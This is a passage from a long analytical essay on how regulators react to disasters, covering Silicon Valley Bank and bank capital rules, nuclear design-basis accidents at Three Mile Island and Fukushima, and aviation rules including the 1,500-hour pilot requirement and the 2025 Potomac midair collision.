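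Kitco (2023) reports that one examiner was responsible for reviewing SVB's interest-rate risk and investments. After a special review in June 2022, the Federal Reserve put SVB on a list of the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. In mid-February 2023, Federal Reserve staff named SVB in a briefing to the board about rising rates. Anyone at the Federal Reserve who read the list could therefore have seen the danger before the bank failed.

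SVB also broke a rule that did apply to it. From July 2022 it had to run its own test of whether it could survive large withdrawals, and it had to hold enough liquid assets to pass. It failed the test repeatedly, and its managers switched to less cautious assumptions. The Federal Reserve's review says supervisors should have ordered immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

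The exemptions contributed to this slowness. They delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years, and staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own work. But the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also blames managers who pursued growth without proper controls. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that the inspector general found examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates affected SVB's bonds.

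Weak supervision and the exemptions probably explain more of SVB's failure than the rules written for the 2008 crisis do. SVB was an extreme case, and an examiner with enough authority could have dealt with it under existing powers. The design of the rules better explains how losses of a trillion dollars or more could build up across the banking system while official capital ratios stayed healthy.

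### What had changed by late 2026

The Federal Reserve saw the danger of basing new rules on SVB alone. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, argued in a letter published with the review by the Federal Reserve (2023) that the Fed should build resilience broadly rather than around specific risks, and he wanted stress tests with several scenarios. Elsewhere in the review, the Fed wrote that its lessons are "not meant to be narrowly reactive" to what happened at SVB.

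In July 2023 regulators proposed new capital rules for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve estimated that the rules would raise the affected banks' capital requirements by 16%. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks. Regulators adopted neither plan. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that new proposals issued in March 2026 formally rescind the 2023 plan.

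The new proposals would instead lower required capital by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for banks in SVB's class and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, called the first reforms after the financial crisis necessary but argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities do harm. Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. They were still not final on 1 December 2026, though Bowman expected to complete them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

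One part of the package does address the way SVB failed. Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* explains that banks of SVB's class would have to count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, phased in over five years. But held-to-maturity bonds accounted for 85% of SVB's losses on securities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), which also quotes a warning from the regulator Travis Hill that the share might have been even higher if capital rules had given SVB a reason to move bonds into that category. So the proposal would cover the smaller part of SVB's losses and could encourage banks to classify more bonds as held-to-maturity, where losses would not count.

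Regulators have already loosened the largest banks' leverage rule, which sets required capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that banks could use the new version from January 2026 and that it is meant to help them trade Treasury bonds. The old version had no bearing on SVB's failure. But a leverage rule requires as much capital for a government bond as for any other asset, so weakening it makes regulators rely more on risk weights that ignore changes in interest rates.

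In July 2023, regulators issued liquidity guidance urging banks to arrange emergency borrowing in advance and test it. These preparations would help in almost any run, but the guidance is not legally binding. The March 2026 proposals concern capital and would not change the withdrawals assumed in calculating the liquidity coverage ratio.

In 2024 the Federal Reserve tried extra stress scenarios, including recessions with rising rates and more expensive deposits, but the results did not affect how much capital any bank had to hold. On 30 September 2026 it adopted a different set of changes by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. Outsiders will be able to point out dangers the scenarios omit, such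 as another rise in rates. Banks will also learn more about how the test works and can arrange their assets to do well in it, much as the one-fifth line gave ferry designers a reason to put long lower holds just behind it.

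## Nuclear rules built around an imagined accident, and Three Mile Island

### The design-basis accident

American nuclear regulators of the 1960s had to write rules for an imagined accident, because no large water-cooled power reactor had yet melted its fuel. They had no real disaster to work from, unlike the Federal Reserve, which could model its stress tests on the 2008 financial crisis.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to decay, at first releasing heat at a few per cent of the reactor's full power. Without cooling water, this heat is enough to melt the fuel.

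A design-basis accident is one that regulators require a plant's safety systems to withstand. A company applying for a licence had to show by calculation that its plant could survive each design-basis accident, even if an important safety component failed at the same time. The most demanding was the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water.

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, pressure about 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps the cooling water liquid far above its normal boiling point. If a pipe more than two feet wide broke, most of the water would flash into steam and blow out in less than a minute. Pumps would have to refill the reactor automatically, since no operator could react in time.

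The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had good reasons to concentrate on this accident. It put the greatest demands on the pumps and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Engineers expected that a plant able to survive it would also survive smaller leaks. In 1967 an AEC task force also reported that molten fuel could breach the containment, so regulators had to rely on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

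### The emergency-cooling hearings

According to the court opinion in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the AEC's general standard required "abundant emergency core cooling" without defining "abundant". In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break before it reached the heated core. The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971 and in November opened a public proceeding on whether to keep them.

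The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, then in his twenties, was one of the main critics. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes his testimony that he was astonished by how many people at the AEC's own laboratories disagreed with its official position.

The AEC announced its final criteria in December 1973. In the calculated accident, the metal tubes around the fuel could get no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), 100°F below the interim limit, and could oxidise through no more than 17% of their thickness. Hotter tubes react quickly with steam, which makes them brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. Opponents also asked for 20 plants to shut down or run at lower power, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. According to ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975), a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal.

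The final criteria required calculations for breaks of many sizes, so they formally covered small leaks. But the large break dominated the arguments, the research and the licensing reviews.

### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a serious accident was. He proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the resulting study that October.

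Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident. For a plant that loses outside electricity, the calculation was:

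0.2 power failures a year × 0.00015 chance that backup cooling fails × 0.2 chance that power stays off for over an hour = 6 in a million a year

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave these estimates for a pressurized-water reactor:

| Starting event | Estimated frequency per reactor | Estimated chance of a core melt per reactor each year |
|---|---|---|
| Break wider than 6 inches | Once in 10,000 years | 3 in a million |
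| Break of 2 to 6 inches | Once in about 3,300 years | 6 in a million |
| Break of ½ to 2 inches | Once in 1,000 years | 20 in a million |
| Loss of outside power | Once in 5 years | 6 in a million |

By these figures, the two classes of smaller break together carried almost nine times the core-melt risk of the large one. Small breaks were more likely, and the pumps meant to deal with them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. In a boiling-water reactor, the other common American type, most of the risk came from routine disturbances. These would require a shutdown about ten times a year, and each time there was a 1.6 in a million chance that all the systems for removing the leftover heat would fail.

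The study estimated the overall chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the figure, and the NRC commissioned a review by a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an online account by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the study's summary ignored their uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979.

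In September 1978, six months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Lewis committee also complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's findings about small breaks, routine disturbances and human error.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

By then an accident of this kind had already begun at a working plant. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at 9.5% power when a false signal closed a valve and cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977), the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open.

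The relief valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank with water in the bottom and steam above. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole cooling system. With the valve open, pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC document. The water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose to its maximum while the system was losing water.

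The operators took the high level to mean that the system had too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. After 20 to 25 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve in the same pipe. The fuel was undamaged, partly because the reactor had been running at low power.

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel. He wanted new instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them to its customers by March 1979.

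### Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox had also supplied the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, it was running at 97% power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped at 36 seconds after 4 a.m., according to the official account reprinted in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The reactor shut down and the relief valve opened. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open.

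A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the lamp showed only that the electrical signal to close the valve had been sent. After two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators then saw the pressurizer filling up, and within about three minutes they had turned off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure.

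The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the system lost more than a third of its water. The top of the core boiled dry, and about half of the fuel melted.

An early NRC notice, *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures. One was that closed valves had blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with those valves closed, so someone had broken an existing rule. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and the presidential commission on the accident concluded that the delay had not significantly changed the outcome.

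Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He has a personal interest in the question, but two crews at different plants misread the same instrument in the same way, which suggests that the training was at fault.

### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter appointed the commission, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission criticised designers and regulators for being preoccupied with large breaks. Machines have to deal with a large break because it happens so fast, but a smaller accident may develop over hours and depend on what people do. Designers and regulators had therefore paid most attention to equipment and too little to operators. The commission thought combinations of minor failures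 should be studied thoroughly because they would happen much more often.

The commission also criticised the industry and the NRC for being preoccupied with regulations and treating compliance as equivalent to safety. It thought rules so numerous and complex could themselves make plants less safe, because meeting them took up so much attention.

But the equipment designed for the large break worked. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The containment, built to withstand the pressure of a large break, held in most of the radioactivity, and the commission expected any effect on public health to be too small to detect.

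Planning can therefore focus too narrowly on an imagined accident, much as laws can focus too narrowly on a real one. At Three Mile Island, the training, instruments and research had this problem more than the equipment did.

### The action plan after 1979

The NRC published an action plan in May 1980 and detailed requirements that November. Some were specific to the accident, and others were much broader.

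| Measure | Other accidents it would help with |
|---|---|
| An indicator of the relief valve's actual position | Very few |
| A meter showing how close the cooling water is to boiling | Most losses of cooling water |
| An engineer available on every shift to advise the operators | Any accident that is hard to understand |
| Emergency instructions based on symptoms | Most accidents, including unexpected ones |

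The new instructions were probably the most useful change. Under the old ones, operators first had to work out which accident they were facing, and at Three Mile Island they got it wrong. Under the new ones, they respond to a symptom such as overheated water, whatever its cause.

The reforms were tested at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985, when an operator's mistake and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps for the steam generators. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group critical of the industry, the generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes and cooling water again escaped through the relief valve. The operators restored the pumps, and the NRC estimated that the fuel could otherwise have been uncovered in 37 minutes. It is hard to know how much the reforms had helped. The NRC then checked whether plants had the required engineer on hand, and its *Issue 125* reports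 that most did.

Much of the plan dealt with operators and what they could see, though overall it was not fitted too closely to the Three Mile Island accident. It did less about events that could disable many safety systems at once. The NRC addressed one such event in 1988, when it required every plant to show that it could cope for some hours without normal or emergency AC power. That rule came largely from probability studies.

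### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which was prepared for waves of about six metres. It flooded the generators and the electrical switchgear, much of which was in basements. Three reactors melted down over the next few days.

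Fukushima is a good test of planning around an imagined accident, although the American action plan did not bind Japan and so its limits did not cause the disaster. A 1990 Japanese design guide said plants did not need to allow for a long loss of mains power, because someone could be expected to repair the lines or the generators. That assumption is reasonable if a storm brings down a power line, but not if a single wave destroys both the repair routes and the backups.

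People had recognised the hazard long before the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* notes that David Okrent's history of the years before 1975 listed floods caused by earthquakes among the dangers plants had to address. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tepco, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it asked for more study and did not raise its defences. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between Tepco, the regulators and the government, so weak regulation explains at least as much as a badly chosen design basis.

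### Losing a large part of a plant

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, such as an airliner crash might cause. Plants bought portable pumps and worked out how to add water and open valves by hand if the control room was lost. Portable pumps can also help when a flood or an earthquake has disabled the permanent ones. American officials briefed Japan's regulator on the measures, but it did not pass the advice on to the power companies. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima disaster thought the measures might have prevented it.

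The American rules were written in response to the September 11 attacks, and they did not require plants to protect the portable equipment from earthquakes or floods. Inspections in 2011 found some of it stored where either could have destroyed it. The plans also generally assumed trouble at only one reactor, whereas three melted down at once at Fukushima. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to protect the equipment and to have enough for every reactor on a site. A 2019 rule combined these requirements with the earlier ones.

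### What probabilistic risk assessment leaves out

Three Mile Island revived probabilistic risk assessment, a method the NRC had just backed away from. The NRC defines it as examining both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. Like the 2009 ferry standard, it considers many possible accidents instead of a few chosen ones. It can show regulators that they are focusing most of their effort on something that contributes little to the risk.

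The result depends on the failure rates used. According to an NRC advisory committee document, NRC staff later thought these rates were generally somewhat higher than the 1975 study had assumed, and that the chance of a core melt might be about three times the study's estimate. American reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years by March 1979. At the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, and at three times that rate it was about 6%. One accident isn't enough to settle which figure was right, but it favours the higher one.

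Failures with a shared cause are harder to account for. The calculation for a loss of outside power treats a long power cut as unlikely because the data came from ordinary cuts. If a flood once in 1,000 years disabled the power lines and every backup, that alone would add a core-melt risk of up to 1,000 in a million a year, more than 160 times the 6 in a million calculated earlier. The NRC's 1975 study did look for shared causes. It called the risk from tidal waves negligible because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves expected, but that reasoning holds only if the expected height is right.

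This study's team had judged large electrical fires unlikely to cause a serious release of radioactivity. In March 1975, before the final report came out, a fire burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then estimated that such fires could add about 20% to the risk from all other causes, but warned that a calculation based on one fire might not apply widely.

The team found no convincing way to estimate the chance of sabotage. It included operators' mistakes, but it is difficult to list every way people might turn off working equipment, as they did at Three Mile Island.

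The NRC therefore uses these calculations alongside engineering judgement and an older approach called defence in depth. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* describes defence in depth as working out how a crisis could happen and then building several levels of protection against it. Extra layers can help even when nobody has estimated the danger correctly, as long as a single event doesn't disable them all.

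## Aviation's move from accident-driven rules to safety data, and the 2025 Washington collision

### The 1,500-hour rule

Unlike nuclear regulators, airlines had many accidents to learn from, and governments often wrote new rules after them. One of the best-known American rules didn't fit even the crash that led to it.

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. The control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were close to a stall, in which they lose much of their lift. Pilots learn to lower the nose to regain speed, but the captain pulled the column back. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

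The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's response as the probable cause. It added that the pilots had not monitored their speed and had chatted when the rules allowed only essential talk, and that the captain had managed the flight badly. It also criticised Colgan's procedures for choosing a speed in icy conditions. Both pilots were probably tired, and the captain had failed several flight tests during his career.

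The captain had about 3,400 flying hours and the first officer about 2,200, and a shortage of hours was not among the causes of the accident. Yet in August 2010 Congress required every airline pilot to hold the certificate that captains already needed, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Until then, a first officer could start with about 250. The FAA later allowed 750 hours for military-trained pilots, and 1,000 or 1,250 for graduates of approved college courses.

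The crash had drawn attention to inexperienced, poorly paid crews at regional airlines, and victims' families campaigned hard for higher standards. Flight hours are also easy to count. Other parts of the same act were closer to the NTSB's findings. They covered stall training, pilots' rest, and a shared database that would show an airline which tests an applicant had failed.

The evidence that requiring 1,500 flight hours makes pilots safer is weak. The FAA's own analysis for its 2013 rule found no measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents. University researchers who followed new pilots at regional airlines found that those with more hours did no better in the airlines' training courses than recent graduates of aviation degrees, and often did worse. Training results are only a rough guide to safety, but accidents are too rare to compare pilots by their accident records.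 In Europe, first officers can start with a few hundred hours after intensive airline-style training, and European airlines have a similar safety record. Many American pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, which prepares them poorly for handling a stall in an airliner in icing conditions.

Defenders of the rule, including the main pilots' union and the families of the Colgan crash victims, reply that time in the air teaches judgement that a simulator cannot. They also point out that deaths on American airlines almost disappeared after Congress acted. But the hours requirement took effect only in August 2013, four and a half years after the Colgan crash, and there had been no major passenger crash in between. If the 2010 act did save lives, its training and rest rules may be the reason.

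### Learning from flights that land safely

Aviation also has a way to find dangers before anyone dies. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

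The FAA fixed that one misunderstanding by clarifying when a pilot may descend after receiving such a clearance. It also set up a national system for reporting mistakes and hazards of any kind. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident.

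Airlines later added two sources of safety data. They download recordings from routine flights, and software picks out events such as an approach flown too fast, whether or not the pilots noticed. They also collect voluntary reports, and a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews them. The FAA normally agrees not to punish honest mistakes reported this way, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate recklessness.

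In 1997 a White House commission, set up after TWA flight 800 exploded, called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. At first the team worked mainly from past accidents, but it studied many together and ranked remedies by how much risk each would remove. The team says it helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

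In 2007 the FAA and the industry also began pooling their data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). A research company, MITRE, removes details that would identify an airline and looks for patterns across all the members. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

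A safety management system is meant to make an organisation act on this information. The organisation must look for hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, choose a remedy and check that it works. The 2010 act that imposed the 1,500-hour rule also required the FAA to make airlines adopt such systems.

Helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport regularly set off the collision-avoidance equipment of airliners coming in to land. The equipment tells the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, and they report the event or their aircraft records it. But a helicopter without the same equipment gets no warning, so its pilot may never know about the event. According to the NTSB's analysis, presented to Congress by its chairwoman, one helicopter operator changed its procedures to reduce the danger after learning that its aircraft had been involved (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB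 Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Most operators did not know that their aircraft had been involved in such events.

### What else could explain the improvement

American airlines did become much safer. Between 1999 and 2009 they had crashes that killed ten or more people more often than once every two years, even leaving out the attacks of September 2001. They then went almost 16 years without a major passenger crash. If crashes had continued at one every two years, the chance of such a long gap would have been:

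e^(−0.5 × 16) = about 1 in 3,000

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but it is much harder to say how much of the gain came from sharing data. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airliners carried better equipment to warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Some of that equipment became compulsory because of accidents. Fatal accident rates also fell in countries that shared much less data.

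The 83% figure comes from the team credited with the improvement. The period it covers also began soon after several major crashes in the mid-1990s, so some improvement was likely anyway. The case for collecting near-miss reports does not depend on this figure, because regulators learn very slowly if they wait for crashes that happen only every few years.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a pilot's annual evaluation flight collided with American Airlines flight 5342 half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

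The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. The route crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and closer if it was farther out over the river. The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters safely clear of airliners, though some Army pilots believed the ceiling did so. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

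Air traffic controllers relied on helicopter crews to see airliners and stay away from them. The Black Hawk's instructor twice said he had the airliner in sight. He had probably got into the habit of replying before he had found the aircraft, a shortcut that Homendy testified was common. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have told them that the airliner was turning towards runway 33. Seventeen seconds before the collision, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for less than a second and blocked most of an instruction to pass behind the airliner.

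One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, though the tower had enough staff to divide the work. The airliner's equipment warned the crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because designers had switched off those instructions below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

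### The close encounters already on record

Several databases held evidence of the danger. Homendy gives these averages for the area around the airport:

| Source | What it recorded | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
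| Radar records | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| The FAA's automatic risk monitoring | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

The last row adds up to 15,214 encounters. Michigan Public (2025) compares this with 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the same period, or one encounter for every 62. In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the total matches the automatic monitoring data she described in later testimony. If her testimony is right, the FAA had this evidence whether or not pilots reported the encounters.

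The total exaggerates the danger because it includes aircraft a mile apart, which the rules allowed and which may be safe if the pilots can see each other. The 85 closest encounters are more informative. In these, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other sideways and 200 feet vertically, and they happened about 26 times a year. If one in 1,000 such encounters ended in a collision, Washington could expect a collision about every 38 years. At one in 100, it would be about every four years. Nobody knows the true ratio, but either collision rate would be alarming at a single airport.

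CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* also found 99 occasions in the 2024 radar records when helicopters on the routes the Black Hawk used came within 500 feet of airplanes taking off or landing.

### Why the data led to no action

Part of the explanation is that different organisations held different data. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, had access to its own pilots' reports and some pooled data, but not to the radar records or the FAA's automatic monitoring. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and collected no flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Defense Department policy required a programme to collect that data, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. The Army also had no near-miss reports on file for the area.

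ASIAS lacked data where the danger was greatest. Its analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges north and south of the airport, from the instructions that collision-avoidance equipment gives to pilots. Closer to the runways, airliners were below 900 feet, where the equipment stopped giving those instructions to spare pilots from false alarms, so encounters there did not appear in the data. The equipment still announced traffic at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record those announcements.

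The FAA's air traffic organisation had the widest access but also missed the danger. Its automatic system generated 874 preliminary reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near collision, because they mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. The Kemeny Commission had criticised nuclear regulators for similarly confusing compliance with safety. In 2022 the FAA also introduced a review process meant to find the causes behind repeated encounters, but withdrew it for revision after three months.

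The tower's controllers had warned of the danger years before the crash. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation of why managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because "hotspot" was a term for places on the ground and did not belong in the chart's specification.

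FAA managers were also supposed to review helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce records of any review of the Washington chart. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one would not speak until she had retired. The FAA had both data and warnings from its own experts, but no one above the tower in the chain of command had to answer the controllers.

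### The NTSB's causes and recommendations

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, first faults the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review routes and data, and failing to act on recommendations. It also blames the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing one another. The other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong.

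The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several are about equipment. Most aircraft near large airports must already broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. The NTSB wants them to carry ADS-B In as well, which receives those broadcasts and can warn a pilot about nearby traffic. In a simulation, such a system would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA responded to one of the NTSB's earlier recommendations for wider use of ADS-B In by saying that its existing requirements were adequate.

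Under other recommendations, the FAA would define what counts as a dangerously close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly tell everyone involved in one. Outside auditors would examine the agency's safety management system, and an independent panel would study its safety culture.

The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and has since redrawn other routes. It also searched existing data for similar conflicts at other American airports with helicopter routes, and found hazards that needed attention. This is good evidence that the older data were usable once someone searched them.

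### The legislation that followed

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, one of two bills Congress has considered, in December 2025. According to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, the bill would widen the use of ADS-B and close a loophole that lets military aircraft fly in the United States without broadcasting their position. The Pentagon withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and security risks. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.

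In April the House passed its own, much broader bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. Its provisions include helicopter routes and controller training. Fox 5 DC's *House approves ALERT Act following deadly midair collision over DC* (2026) reports the sponsors' claim that it responds to all 50 recommendations. The NTSB had criticised an early version but said the actions required by the amended bill would meet its recommendations once completed, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology that was not ready to install, which would lead to waivers and delays.

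Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reports that the NTSB urged lawmakers in July to reconcile the two bills. On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle. Under it, civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. Ted Cruz, the senator behind the ROTOR Act, said the measure would make all planes in busy airspace broadcast their location, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). But Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the requirements for military aircraft were still under negotiation. Neither chamber had yet voted on a combined bill.

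The requirement for ADS-B In covers more than the circumstances of this collision. It would help pilots avoid many kinds of aircraft at any airport where those aircraft are broadcasting their positions, and the NTSB had asked for it after earlier collisions with different causes.

Military broadcasting mattered less in this accident than the dispute over it suggests. The Black Hawk was not sending an ADS-B signal, but the NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive a signal. Military broadcasting becomes much more useful once airliners can receive it, so it makes sense to require both.

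The type of equipment will also affect whether pilots notice a warning. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) notes that the House bill would let private aircraft use portable receivers. The Black Hawk's pilots had tablets that could have shown the airliner and warned them 48 seconds before the collision. The pilots were probably not looking at the tablets while flying low at night, and they could not have heard an alert over the noise. A portable device is cheaper and better than nothing, but under a law that accepts it, an aircraft may count as protected even though its pilot will miss the warning.

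Equipment does little about the FAA's failure to act on what it knew. The ALERT Act comes closer, if its sponsors are right that it covers the recommendations on data, audits and route reviews. A public database would put pressure on the agency by letting airlines, reporters and victims' families see a cluster of close encounters. But the FAA already had the numbers in 2024, and the controllers had already proposed a remedy. None of the 50 recommendations would require managers to answer such a proposal by a deadline and give their reasons in writing. That requirement would have cost almost nothing, and it would apply equally to hazards unrelated to helicopters.

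## Accident-driven rules that worked, and what studies of many disasters show

When a rule works, there is no second disaster to investigate, so few people write about it. The lifeboat rule and the cockpit doors are well known because something went wrong later. Nobody has a full list of accident-driven rules, so a collection of failures cannot show how often such rules fail. Ten failures would be half of the total if there were 20 rules, but only 2% if there were 500.

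Picking out successes creates the opposite bias. If a type of disaster happens once in 20 years on average, it has a 61% chance of not happening in the next ten years, even if the new rule does nothing. The most convincing successes involve hazards that recur often enough to test the rule many times.

### Icebergs and wind shear

Icebergs drift towards the shipping lanes off Newfoundland every year. The International Ice Patrol began watching for them in 1913, the year after the *Titanic* sank, and has stopped only for the two world wars. At first, its crews found the southeasternmost iceberg and followed it until it melted, broadcasting warnings to ships. The patrol now publishes the boundary of the dangerous area.

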